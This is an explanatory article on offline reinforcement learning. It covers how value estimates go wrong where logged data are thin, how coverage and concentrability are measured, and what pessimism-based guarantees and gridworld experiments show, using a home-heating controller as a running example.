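# Data coverage and sparsity as signals of unreliable decisions in offline reinforcement learning

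## How learning from a fixed log goes wrong where data are thin

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions that earn as much reward as possible, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed log of past decisions and their results. The usual reason for working this way is that, in clinical trials or online teaching, accurate simulators of people are hard to build, and a half-trained program that experiments on real patients or students can do harm (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*).

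In home heating, for example, a controller might read the time and the indoor and outdoor temperatures every hour. These readings are the *state*, and the heater power it then sets is the *action*. The *reward* for that hour might be a comfort score minus the cost of the energy. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each possible action. Heating at six in the morning uses energy then but makes the home more comfortable at seven, so the controller has to count later rewards too. It usually *discounts* them by multiplying a reward t hours away by γᵗ, where γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 due in two hours counts as 8.1 now. The *value estimate*, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the predicted discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

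Now suppose a family has set the heater by hand for three winters while a meter kept the log. The *behaviour policy* is whatever made the recorded decisions, whether a person or a program, and here it is the family's habits. An offline method must find a policy that does better than the family did, so it has to make different choices. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) identifies this as the difficulty, because the program has to predict the results of choices that the log may not contain.

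### The Bellman update

Many offline methods learn their value estimates through the Bellman update. The program takes one record from the log: in state s the family chose action a, the hour brought reward r, and the house ended up in state s′. It computes its current estimate for every action possible in s′ and picks the highest. It multiplies that number by the discount, adds r, and moves Q(s, a) towards the result:

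target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The program then takes another record, and it goes through the log many times. Only one of the target's two terms, r, is observed. The other is the program's own earlier estimate, maximized over all actions at s′, including those the family never tried there.

Picking the highest estimate favours overestimates. Say four heater settings are all truly worth 10, and the estimates are 8, 9, 11 and 12. The errors average zero, but the maximum is 12, which is 2 too high. Estimates that are too high win the comparison and enter the target, while those that are too low have no effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the offline problem as this old selection effect with a second difficulty, that the winning action may not be in the log.

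For example, suppose the best recorded setting at eight o'clock is worth 10. Full power, which the family never used at that hour, is also worth 10, but its estimate is 15. The update for the seven o'clock state uses this higher estimate, giving 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 instead of 9, which is 4.5 too high. The estimate for the six o'clock state is then too high by 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. Both of these inflated estimates are for settings the family did use, perhaps hundreds of times. An estimate can therefore be wrong even for a decision with plenty of data, if the path from it leads to a state where data are missing.

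In this chain the error fades with distance, but errors can also build up. Suppose that in every state the missing action's estimate is 5 higher than that of an equally good recorded action. Each update then adds a new error to the one already carried over, and the recorded action's estimate settles 45 too high, since 0.9 × (45 + 5) = 45. If the missing action's estimate is instead 20 per cent higher than the recorded one's, each update multiplies future value by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and the estimates grow without limit. Neural networks make such linked errors likely because raising the estimate for one action tends to raise the estimates for similar actions.

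If the controller could run trials while learning, it would mostly correct this error itself. It would try full power at eight, the house would get too hot, and the estimate would drop. Offline learning includes no such trial, so the estimate stays at 15.

### Extrapolation error

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this failure extrapolation error and ran the early experiments on it. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, then a leading algorithm, which trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions with high estimates. In each test, one DDPG agent supplied a log of a million steps, and a second agent learned from the log without interacting with the simulator.

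The three tests used different logs. In one, the first agent acted with heavy random noise so that the log would cover a wide range of actions. In another, both agents trained side by side on the same growing log. The last used a log of a fully trained expert's decisions. The second agent did much worse than the first in all three tests. The side-by-side result is the most striking because the gap appeared in every trial even though the agents shared an algorithm and a log. Only the first agent's mistakes led to new records that corrected them. With the expert's log, the second agent soon drifted into actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged because the log contained almost nothing about what follows a bad decision.

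Each test used only five random seeds, though the pattern was consistent. Fujimoto and colleagues also found that DDPG learned well from just 5,000 steps of random actions on two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, because random actions adequately cover such small spaces. A follow-up on Atari games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), found that existing algorithms performed worse than the policy that had produced the log, and that the best performers had stable value estimates.

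A larger log does not necessarily fix the problem. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, in which performance rose and then collapsed as training went on. Larger logs did not generally prevent the collapse, which distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting. Adding more records of the same behavior leaves the same gaps in coverage. Methods have improved a great deal since, but *SMAC* (2026) still describes value estimation errors as the main problem that offline methods try to overcome.

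### Missing actions, rare actions and gaps

Learning from a fixed log goes wrong for different reasons when an action is missing from the log, appears in it rarely, or falls in a gap between recorded points. The literature does not clearly separate these kinds of thin data. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026), for instance, attributes the trouble to "weakly represented" actions, which could mean any of the three.

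When an action is missing from the log, its estimate depends entirely on how the network extrapolates from the data. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports that common networks extrapolate in a roughly straight line, so estimates that are rising at the edge of the data keep rising beyond it. On one Hopper log, the recorded actions averaged 0.62 of the largest possible size, while the actions with the highest estimates averaged 0.95. Layer normalisation, a popular stabilising technique, lowered the second average only to 0.94. These figures don't prove the estimates wrong, since extreme actions are sometimes the best ones.

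A method can learn a bad policy even from a log in which every decision is optimal. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, A and B, where only B in the first state earns a reward, of 1. The best policy takes B in the first state, then A in the second to return to the first. The log holds one record of each of these decisions. A method that averages over similar records values both recorded state-action pairs correctly. But because each action has only one record, the method gives that action the same value in both states. With a discount of 0.9, the values are about 5.26 for B and 4.74 for A, so the method picks B in both states, even though B earns nothing in the second.

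When an action is rare in the log, its estimated value can be wrong by chance. If its reward varies by about 4 around the average, the typical error is 4 with one record, 2 with four and 0.4 with a hundred. Many methods therefore subtract a penalty that shrinks as the number of records grows. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a single record of each decision is enough to evaluate a policy exactly when outcomes involve no randomness, but that random outcomes may require infinitely many. Rare actions may also be estimated poorly because a network fits the log as a whole, so a state-action pair that makes up a ten-thousandth of the log hardly affects the fit.

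A log can also have gaps between recorded settings, as when it has the heater at 2 kilowatts and at 4 but never at 3. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, tested this on a walk along a line from −10 to 10, with rewards rising towards one end and logs of various shapes. The value network's errors stayed low inside or near the region that the records enclosed, and the network struggled outside it. They also prove, for an idealised network, a limit on how far the estimate at a new point can differ from the estimate at the nearest record, and the limit tightens as the distance shrinks. The limit does not bound the estimate's error, so if the boiler resonates only at 3 kilowatts, a smooth curve between the neighbouring settings will miss it.

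Avoiding gaps in the data can also hurt performance. Li and colleagues took a log of a robot crossing a maze and removed small patches of data along the route to the goal, and three leading methods failed badly. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites later work in which a limited, controlled step beyond the data improved results.

### Count, density, support and coverage

The *count* is the number of times a state-action pair (a situation and an action taken in it) appears in the log. Counts work when there are few possible pairs. When the state includes temperatures recorded in fractions of a degree, almost every exact pair has a count of zero or one, so the useful measure is *density*, the share of the log that falls in or near a region. *Sparsity* is a low count or low density in a region the log reaches. *Out-of-distribution* means outside the region the log represents.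 Density falls gradually, so the boundary of that region depends on a chosen threshold.

*Support* is the set of pairs the behaviour policy could produce, however rarely. If a family uses full power on one evening in a thousand, full power is in the support even if one winter's log doesn't contain it. Levine and colleagues show why the difference between support and density matters, using a robot on a row of squares whose goal lies to the right and whose behaviour policy strongly prefers going left. The best action is rare in this example, so a method can find the best route if it only keeps the new policy within the support, but not if it keeps the policy close to the log's proportions.

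*Coverage* is how well the log represents the state-action pairs that a given policy would visit, so the same log can cover one policy well and another badly. Theorists measure it with the *concentrability coefficient*, the largest ratio, across all pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the log. If a pair accounts for 20 per cent of a new heating policy's decisions but only 1 per cent of the log, its ratio is 20. If the policy visits a pair that the log distribution never produces, the ratio is infinite. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) distinguishes coverage of one good policy from coverage of every possible policy, which is far harder to achieve.

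None of these quantities measures error directly. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of data, and more data would reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the outcome itself, such as somebody opening a window, and more data would not remove it. Density can at best track the epistemic part. *Density-based* methods apply *conservatism*, lowering value estimates or restricting the policy, where few data lie nearby. *Uncertainty-based* methods try to estimate how wrong the prediction may be and apply conservatism accordingly, often with an *ensemble*, several separately trained models whose disagreement serves as the measure. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that unfamiliar actions carry more epistemic uncertainty and hence larger errors. That is plausible, but experiments are needed to check whether a trained network's uncertainty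 signal behaves that way.

### The D4RL benchmark

Much of the experimental evidence comes from *D4RL*, a collection of tasks that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) introduced. They built it because earlier tests relied on logs from partly trained programs and did little to separate simple methods from sophisticated ones. For each task, researchers train a method on a fixed log, then run the resulting policy in a simulator to measure its actual reward.

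The most popular tasks make three simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d) move forward. Their logs come in five kinds:

| Dataset | Source of the decisions | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| random | an untrained policy with random settings | 1 million |
| medium | a partly trained policy | 1 million |
| medium-replay | everything recorded in training up to the medium level | about 100,000 to 200,000 |
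| medium-expert | equal parts expert and weaker decisions | 2 million |
| expert | a fully trained policy | typically 1 million |

The datasets differ in breadth as well as in the skill of the policies that collected them. Medium-replay is small but varied because many successive policies contributed to it, while the expert dataset is large but narrow.

Maze2D and AntMaze require a method to join pieces of different recorded journeys to reach a goal. Maze2D uses a ball, and AntMaze uses a four-legged robot that gets no reward until it arrives. In Adroit, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom must open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen and move a ball, with as few as 25 human demonstrations per task. Other tasks cover kitchen chores for a robot arm, traffic control and simulated driving.

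The normalised score is 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return), so random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. On HalfCheetah, where the expert return is 12,135 and the random return is about −280, a return of 5,232 gives a score of 44.4.

Fu and colleagues list randomness in the environment among the things D4RL does not explore in depth. When outcomes hardly vary, a single record of an action is quite informative, so D4RL scores are weak evidence of how well a method handles rare actions with noisy results.

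D4RL remains the default benchmark, although Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (*Minari*, 2026) point out that its logs depend on simulator software that nobody maintains any more. They regenerated the logs for the maze, hand and kitchen tasks and made new locomotion logs with stronger experts. Scores on the new locomotion logs can't be compared directly with scores on the old ones. For example, plain imitation of the log scores 95.2 on the new HalfCheetah medium data, compared with 36.1 on D4RL's version.

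An action with few records may still be well understood, and a decision with hundreds of records may depend on an error two steps later. Thin data is therefore a good sign of an untrustworthy decision only in some cases.

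## Proofs that link coverage to error

A penalty that shrinks as records accumulate follows from a standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality. Take n independent rewards, each between 0 and 1. The probability that their average misses the true mean by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting that expression equal to a failure rate δ and solving for t gives a margin of error that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

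t = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For any fixed δ the margin is a constant times 1/√n, so it takes four times as many records to halve it.

### Lower confidence bounds

Suppose a log holds 400 trials of action A, with an average reward of 0.60, and 4 trials of action B, with an average of 0.90. B is the better choice by average reward. Subtracting 1/√n from each average, where n is the number of trials, lowers A by 0.05 to 0.55 and B by 0.50 to 0.40, so the choice switches to A.

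A penalty of 1/√n is fairly lax, since it corresponds to a δ of about 0.27 for each action. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) divides δ among the actions so that all the margins hold at once. With two actions and 95 per cent confidence, its formula multiplies 1/√n by 1.48, which gives lower bounds of 0.53 for A and 0.16 for B. Any multiplier above two thirds favours A here. With a multiplier of 1, B would need to maintain its average of 0.90 over nine trials to be favoured instead.

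B may still be better than A, and its four good results are some evidence for that. The rule limits the loss from choosing wrongly. If all the margins hold, the chosen action's true reward is at least its lower bound. That bound is at least as high as the best action's lower bound, which is at most two margins below the best action's true reward. So the loss is at most twice the best action's margin. This limit is 0.10 if A is best and 1.0 if B is best, and a limit of 1.0 is no use when rewards only run from 0 to 1.

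The limit does not depend on the margins of the other actions. Picking the action with the highest average gives no such protection, because a single rarely tried action with a lucky result can be chosen over the best one. Rashidinejad and colleagues illustrate this with a best action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and several others that give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the log has only one trial of one of the others and that trial gave 1, that action has the highest average. They prove that for any log of 500 records or more there is a problem in which the best action makes up about 91 per cent of the log and the highest-average rule still loses almost 0.3 on average. With the lower-bound rule, the loss shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of records in the log.

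### Pessimistic value iteration

With a sequence of decisions, the estimate for one step depends on estimates for later steps, so the penalty has to enter before an inflated value can spread. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, do this with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. It handles a task of H steps by working backwards from the last one. At each step, the algorithm:

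1. estimates, for every state-action pair, the immediate reward plus the value it has already computed for the next state;
2. subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a);
3. cuts the result off at zero and at the most reward that the remaining steps could bring;
4. picks the action with the highest result in each state, and uses that result as the state's value when it moves to the step before.

The count-based version in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) sets the penalty to

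Γ(s, a) = C₀ · H · ln(HSA/δ) / √n(s, a)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and C₀ is a constant. The factor H is there because a wrong prediction about the next state can cost all the reward that remains. A pair with no records gets the same penalty as a pair with one.

In the heating example, the estimates at eight o'clock were 10 for the best recorded setting and 15 for the untried full power. Suppose the penalty is 10/√n and the recorded setting has 400 records. The penalty lowers the estimates to 9.5 and 5, so the seven o'clock target uses 9.5 and comes to 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55 before its own penalty. That is slightly below the correct value of 9, whereas the target without a penalty was 13.5.

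Jin and colleagues prove that if Γ really does bound the estimation error everywhere with probability 1 − ξ, then with that probability

loss ≤ 2 · Σ over steps of E*[ Γ(s, a) ]

where E* is an average over the states and actions that the *optimal* policy would go through. The algorithm doesn't know that policy, yet its loss depends only on how well the log covers it. Say the best route has three steps, with 100, 100 and 4 records. The values of 1/√n are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, so the last step accounts for 0.5 of a total of 0.7. Raising the other two counts to 10,000 would only bring the total down to 0.52. Records of decisions off the route don't affect the limit at all, whether there are three of them or three million.

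The proof allows any behaviour policy, even one that changes over time. It mainly requires that rewards and next states depend only on the recorded state and action. For example, a family might turn up the heating because it expects guests, who also warm the house. This would break the condition unless the log records the guests.

Theorems by Buckman and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, also from 2020, support pessimism when coverage is poor. For problems with a linear structure, Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case than a sum of this form, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and on H. In the worst case, then, no algorithm can avoid the part of the loss that comes from thin data along the best route.

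### Coverage of every policy and of one good policy

The concentrability coefficient captures the same dependence on data. In symbols, for a policy π, it is

C(π) = max over (s, a) of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

where d is the pair's share of π's decisions, with later ones discounted, and μ is its share of the log. In the example with 404 trials, always choosing A has a coefficient of 404/400 = 1.01, and always choosing B has one of 404/4 = 101. The quantity √(C/N) is then 0.05 for A and 0.50 for B, which are the penalties from before. In a one-step problem, the coefficient and the count carry the same information.

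The coefficient compares single decisions, which is a much weaker requirement than comparing whole trajectories. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state, two actions and a behaviour policy that chooses each action with equal probability. A policy that always takes the same action has a coefficient of 2. But over twenty steps, only about one recorded trajectory in a million consists of that action alone, so a method that needs complete matching trajectories would have almost no usable data.

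Before the work on pessimism, guarantees typically required a small coefficient for *every* candidate policy, because the method might choose one that the log hardly covers and whose value it has overestimated. This requirement is often impossible to meet. Jiang and Xie describe a branching tree in which each sequence of actions leads somewhere different. With two actions and twenty steps, there are 1,048,576 paths, and the coefficient of the worst-covered path is at least that large whatever the log contains. But if a tenth of the recorded journeys follow the best path, the coefficient for that path is at most 10.

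When a method uses pessimistic value estimates, the log only has to cover one good policy. A method can lose reward by overrating the policy it chooses or by underrating a good one. Pessimistic estimates stay below the true values, so they don't overrate any policy, and how far they underrate a good policy depends on how well the log covers that policy alone. If the log doesn't cover the optimal policy, the method still does nearly as well as any other policy that the log covers.

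Rashidinejad and colleagues worked out how fast the loss falls under this weaker condition and the fastest it could fall. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and C is the coefficient of the optimal policy.

| Problem | Loss with the lower-bound rule | Worst-case loss that no method can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one decision, C of 2 or more | √(C/N) | √(C/N) |
| S states (at least two), one decision | √(S(C−1)/N) + S/N | √(S(C−1)/N) + S/N |
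| S states, sequences of decisions | √(SC/((1−γ)⁵N)) | √(S(C−1)/((1−γ)³N)) + S/((1−γ)²N) |

In the one-decision problems the two columns match, so the rule is as good as any. For sequences they differ by a factor of 1/(1−γ)² in the number of records, which is 100 when γ is 0.9. They also differ when C is slightly above 1. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey, reports that later work settled the best possible rate for methods that learn a model of a problem with finitely many states. The S/N terms come from states in which the log never shows the best action.

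When C is close to 1, the log is nearly an expert's, and the loss can fall as fast as 1/N. The lower-bound rule usually does well, but when there is a single state and the best action makes up more than half the log, copying the most frequent action does better, with an error that shrinks exponentially with N. A high count is useful there for a different reason. The behaviour policy was good, so its preferences are evidence about which action is best. Copying fails with several states when the log is mostly expert overall but favours the wrong action in a few of them. In such a problem, the loss from copying the most frequent action stays at least C − 1 however large the log gets.

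### States that a good policy rarely visits

Under the coefficient, a pair needs data in proportion to how often the good policy visits it. Recent work on *average-reward* problems, where the aim is the highest long-run reward per step with no discounting, shows that this can be the wrong proportion. In the long run, a good policy spends a fixed share of its time in each state. That share is zero for *transient* states, which the policy passes through on the way to better states and never revisits. A ratio based on long-run shares would therefore require no data on them.

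*Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) proves that some data on these states are necessary. Its example has a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, which gives none. Each state offers an action "stay", which always works, and an action "leave", which rarely does. The best policy is to stay in the good state and leave the bad one. Leaving might succeed once in a million attempts in the good state and once in twenty in the bad state. If the log holds a million records of each action in the good state and twenty of each in the bad state, there is about a 13 per cent chance that it contains no successful attempt to leave either state. "Stay" and "leave" then look identical in the data, and the learner has to guess. If it guesses "leave" in the good state and "stay" in the bad one,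 it will eventually move to the bad state and receive no reward from then on.

A policy learned from finite data will probably differ from the best one somewhere, and it may occasionally leave the well-covered region and be unable to recover. With a short horizon or heavy discounting, a rare departure does little harm, but over an unlimited run it can ruin the policy's performance. For example, a good heating policy would hardly ever let the indoor temperature fall to 5 degrees, but a controller trained without data from cold houses may fail to warm one up.

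Zurek and colleagues define a *policy hitting radius* T, the expected time that the good policy needs to reach a suitable central state from the worst starting point. Roughly T² records of the good policy's action in each transient state are enough, and this number hardly grows with the rest of the log. They also prove that a number of records proportional to T can be too few. If T is 20, the requirement is between about 20 and 400 records per state, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result so far applies only to problems with finitely many states. In those problems, a sparse region can be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether its few records include the actions that lead back to the central state.

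### Directions in a linear model

Count penalties treat every state-action pair as a separate unknown, so that nothing recorded about one pair helps with another. Most practical methods do generalise between pairs, and then the number of nearby records stops being the right measure. The clearest case is a linear model, in which rewards and transitions are weighted sums of known features. Jin and colleagues use this penalty for it:

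Γ(s, a) = β · √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ),  with Λ = λI + Σ over records of φφᵀ

Here φ lists the pair's features, β scales the penalty, and λ is a small constant, often 1, that keeps the calculation stable. The matrix Λ adds up how much data the log has on each combination of features. People call the penalty *elliptical* because points with equal penalties form an ellipse.

For example, suppose a house has one heater upstairs and one downstairs, and each of the two features is 1 when its heater is on and 0 when it is off. The log has 100 hours with only the upstairs heater on, 100 hours with only the downstairs heater on, and none with both on. With λ = 1, Λ has 101 in both diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is β√(1/101 + 1/101) ≈ 0.14β for using both heaters and β√(1/101) ≈ 0.10β for using only the upstairs one. The untried combination is estimated about as well as if it had 50 records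 of its own, because its effect is the sum of two effects that the log measures well.

Now suppose another family always ran both heaters together, for 200 hours. Its log gives an accurate estimate of their total effect, but any split of that total between the two heaters fits the log equally well. The penalty for running the upstairs heater alone is 0.71β, five times the penalty for the untried action in the other house. Both logs have 200 records, and both untried actions have a count of zero and are one feature away from the nearest record. Counts and distances therefore can't show that the prediction is good for the first house but close to a guess for the second.

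A count-based penalty is a special case of this one. If every state-action pair has its own feature, Λ is just a list of counts, and the penalty for a pair seen n times is β/√(n + λ). Jiang and Xie describe a version of the concentrability coefficient that compares directions instead of pairs. In the house that never ran both heaters at once, the policy of always running both has an infinite ordinary coefficient and a directional coefficient of 4.

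These gains depend on the linear model being right. If running both heaters trips a fuse, the prediction for the pair is badly wrong even though the penalty is small. A linear value estimate for the best policy also isn't enough if the environment isn't linear. *Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) recounts earlier proofs that learning can be impractical under that weaker assumption, even when the data cover all feature directions. In one example with only two states, the best policy can't be identified even from an infinite log.

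### Good coverage that still isn't enough

In offline reinforcement learning with neural networks and other flexible models, a log that covers every policy well does not guarantee low error, even if the class of functions the method can choose from includes the correct value function, a condition called *realizability*. Chen and Jiang conjectured this in 2019, and Foster and colleagues proved it. Similar conditions are sufficient in ordinary prediction, where the log contains the answers.

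Their construction has only two actions and two candidate value functions, and the correct value function of every policy is one of the two. No policy has a concentrability coefficient above 16. Even so, any method that uses fewer records than a constant times the cube root of the number of states will lose a fixed fraction of the largest possible reward on some problem of this kind. With 10¹⁸ states, which is few when the state is an image, the cube root is a million. The required number of records grows without limit as the state space grows, even though the coverage stays just as good. The theorem applies to every method, including those that use a penalty.

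The cause is what Foster and colleagues call *over-coverage*. The log includes states that no policy could reach, and these create misleading correlations with the states that matter. A second theorem covers logs that come from a mixture of actual policies, which contain only reachable states but give a lot of weight to states that are very unlikely at other times. The number of records needed is then either nearly as large as before or exponential in the coefficient or in 1/(1−γ). These problems are hard because of extra data in irrelevant places, which a density measure would count as a strength.

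Guarantees for flexible models therefore need a stronger condition, usually *Bellman completeness*, which requires that applying the Bellman update to any function in the class gives a function in the class. Without it, a class that contains the final answer may be unable to represent the intermediate targets that the method has to fit. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which the estimates diverge even though the log is infinite, each fit is exact, and the correct answer lies in a class with a single adjustable number.

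Completeness is an awkward condition to rely on because enlarging the class, for example by switching to a larger network, can break it. Each added function's update must also be in the class. In ordinary prediction, a larger network doesn't make the best available fit worse.

### Using the proofs in practice

A practitioner usually can't compute a concentrability coefficient. It depends on how often a new policy would visit each state-action pair, which depends on how the environment responds to decisions nobody has made yet. When the new policy is the optimal one, the policy itself is also unknown. One-step problems are an exception, because an action's coefficient is one divided by its share of the log. Pessimistic value iteration doesn't take the coefficient as an input, so people can run it without knowing how good the coverage is, but they can't calculate how good the resulting policy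 will be.

The constants in the proofs are also far too large to use directly. For problems with several states and one decision, Rashidinejad and colleagues use the penalty √(2000 · ln(2SA/δ) / n). With ten states, four actions and δ = 0.05, a state-action pair needs 14,756 records before its penalty falls below 1, the entire range of the reward. For sequences of decisions, with 1,000 states, a coefficient of 10 and γ = 0.9, their rate requires around a billion records to limit the loss to a tenth of the largest possible value, even with the constants left out. Anyone who applies such a penalty has to choose its size by other means, and the guarantee doesn't carry over to a smaller penalty chosen by trial and error.

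These numbers describe the hardest problem that fits the assumptions. A log that falls well short of them may still produce a good policy, particularly if outcomes hardly vary or if good and bad actions are far apart. Similarly, the lower bounds prove that some problem defeats every method, but not that a given hospital's or factory's problem resembles it. How the bounds depend on the data is more useful than the absolute numbers. A practitioner can expect error to fall slowly as more records of the same decisions are added, and should look at the step with the least data in a promising sequence of decisions instead of the average density of the log.

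With neural networks, the theorems apply even less directly. A common shortcut treats the network's last layer as the features φ and computes the elliptical penalty from them. Jiang and Xie note that this breaks the guarantee, and Steier warns that linear bounds applied to arbitrary network features can give misleading confidence. Ensembles are another practical substitute for the penalties. Many methods instead keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy by penalising the logarithm of the ratio between their action probabilities. Jiang and Xie consider this a weak safeguard. If the new policy takes an action 1,000 times as often as the behaviour policy did, the logarithm is only 6.9. Modest ratios also multiply over time, so a ratio of 1.5 at each of twenty steps exceeds 3,000 over the whole trajectory.

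Steier advises estimating stand-ins for coverage, such as density ratios or the quantity inside the elliptical penalty, and setting a threshold for them before deploying a policy. Where coverage is poor, he suggests estimating a range for the policy's value and delaying deployment until more data arrive. He also proposes checking the model itself by fitting value functions to data from a random policy and seeing whether the errors on held-out records grow with the horizon. This check is sensible, but hospitals and factories seldom have data from a random policy, and their ordinary logs let them test the model only where there are records.

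Jiang and Xie also describe a method that maximises a policy's worst plausible *improvement* over a reference policy, such as the behaviour policy, rather than its worst plausible value. The resulting policy is never worse than the reference, as long as the set of plausible environments includes the true one. For someone who already has a working policy, this guarantee may be more useful than a guarantee of closeness to an optimal policy whose coverage nobody can measure.

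## Small simulations where the right answer is known

In a simulation with a few dozen states, researchers can compute the true value of any policy and measure exactly how much reward a method loses, whereas a theorem can only put a limit on that loss. They also control how the logged data is generated, so they can often trace a failure to particular records.

### Why overestimates do more harm

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, start from a result about any choice that rests on estimates. Let f(x) be the true value of option x and f̂(x) its estimate. Someone picks x̂, the option with the highest estimate, when the best option is x*. The *regret*, or value lost by that choice, then satisfies

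f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ min over x of { [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + max over x of [ f̂(x) − f(x) ]

The first term is small if at least one good option has an estimate that isn't much too low, but the second is small only if no option has an estimate that is much too high. In offline reinforcement learning the options are policies, which far outnumber the records. Even a grid of 64 squares with four actions per square has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ policies that pick one action in each square.

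The example is an extreme case of a rarely tried action that looks best by luck. It has one decision and 1,000 actions. The best action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and has 10,000 trials in the log. The other 999 actions each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and have one trial each. At least one of these single trials almost certainly gave a reward of 1, so choosing the action with the highest average reward almost always loses 0.98 in expected reward. In the formula, the first term is close to zero and the second is 0.99, so the whole loss comes from overestimation.

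Buckman and colleagues expect most real problems to resemble this one. They argue that good policies are rare and most policies have little data behind them, so a policy chosen because its value was overestimated is probably bad. They don't measure this, but it fits the overestimation that researchers have seen in deep reinforcement learning.

### Penalties on uncertainty and on distance from the log

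Without a penalty, the value of a state under a policy π is

B(s) = Σ over a of π(a|s) · [ r̂(s, a) + γ · average of V(s′) ]

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, r̂ is the average recorded reward, and the last average runs over the next states in the log. Buckman and colleagues compare two ways of lowering this value:

uncertainty-aware: V(s) = B(s) − α · u(s)

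proximal: V(s) = B(s) − α · TV(s) / (1−γ)²

In the first rule, u(s) is a high-probability upper bound on the error of B(s). In the second, TV(s) is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move between actions to turn the log's action frequencies into the policy's. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of either penalty.

For the uncertainty-aware rule, they prove that the regret is at most

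min over π of { shortfall of π + (1+α) · uncertainty of π } + (1−α) · max over π of uncertainty of π

The shortfall is how far π's true value lies below the optimal policy's. Raising α from 0 to 1 at most doubles the shortfall due to uncertainty about a good policy, and it removes the shortfall due to uncertainty about all the others. With α at 1, a few expert trajectories among thousands of random ones are enough to learn a good policy, whereas imitating the whole log would give a mostly random one.

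The proximal penalty can prevent a switch to a better action however much data there is. Suppose a family sets the heater to 2 kilowatts on 90 per cent of evenings and to 3 kilowatts on the rest. The true values are 10 and 10.1, the log's averages match them, and the proximal penalty is 1 for each unit of probability moved. Switching entirely to 3 kilowatts moves 0.9 of the probability, so it gains 0.09 in value but incurs a penalty of 0.9. The method therefore keeps copying the family, whether the log covers a hundred evenings or a million. With a count penalty of 1/√n, where n is the number of evenings at each setting, 2 kilowatts also scores higher after a hundred evenings, at 9.89 against 9.78. After a million evenings the count penalties are close to zero, and the method switches to 3 kilowatts.

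In a single state, the exact solution of the proximal rule keeps the log's probability for every action whose value is within α/(1−γ)² of the best, and moves the remaining probability to the best action. This margin does not depend on the number of records. When α is at least 1−γ, the margin covers the whole range of possible values, so the method imitates the log.

Buckman and colleagues show that the proximal penalty is an uncertainty penalty with the crudest possible error bound. It penalizes every departure from the log as if nothing were known about the new action, even when the log has 10,000 records of that action. They argue that any principled schedule for shrinking α as the log grows would need an uncertainty estimate, which might as well be used directly. In offline learning, one also cannot choose α by trying out the resulting policies.

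### The gridworld and MinAtar experiments

To test these predictions, Buckman and colleagues built an 8-by-8 grid with four actions, random rewards and a 20 per cent chance of moving in a random direction. They compared imitation, an unpenalised method and both penalised methods, averaging over 1,000 trials. In one experiment, they varied the behaviour policy from random to optimal and kept the log at 2,000 steps, or about eight for each state-action pair if spread evenly. In the other, the behaviour policy acted at random half the time, and they varied the log from one step to 200,000.

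The method with an uncertainty penalty performed best and approached the optimal policy as the log grew. The unpenalised method also approached it, but performed badly when the behaviour policy was close to deterministic and left many actions untried. Imitation performed as well as the policy it copied. The proximal method stayed somewhat above imitation but did not reach the optimum even with the largest logs.

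The experiment's u(s) came from Hoeffding's inequality, so the winning penalty was a constant divided by the square root of the count. In a small grid where each state-action pair has its own estimate, a count penalty measures both density and uncertainty. The experiment is good evidence that penalties based on counts work better than penalties based on closeness to the log's action frequencies, but it can't show that uncertainty works better than density. The strength of both penalties was chosen by manual search.

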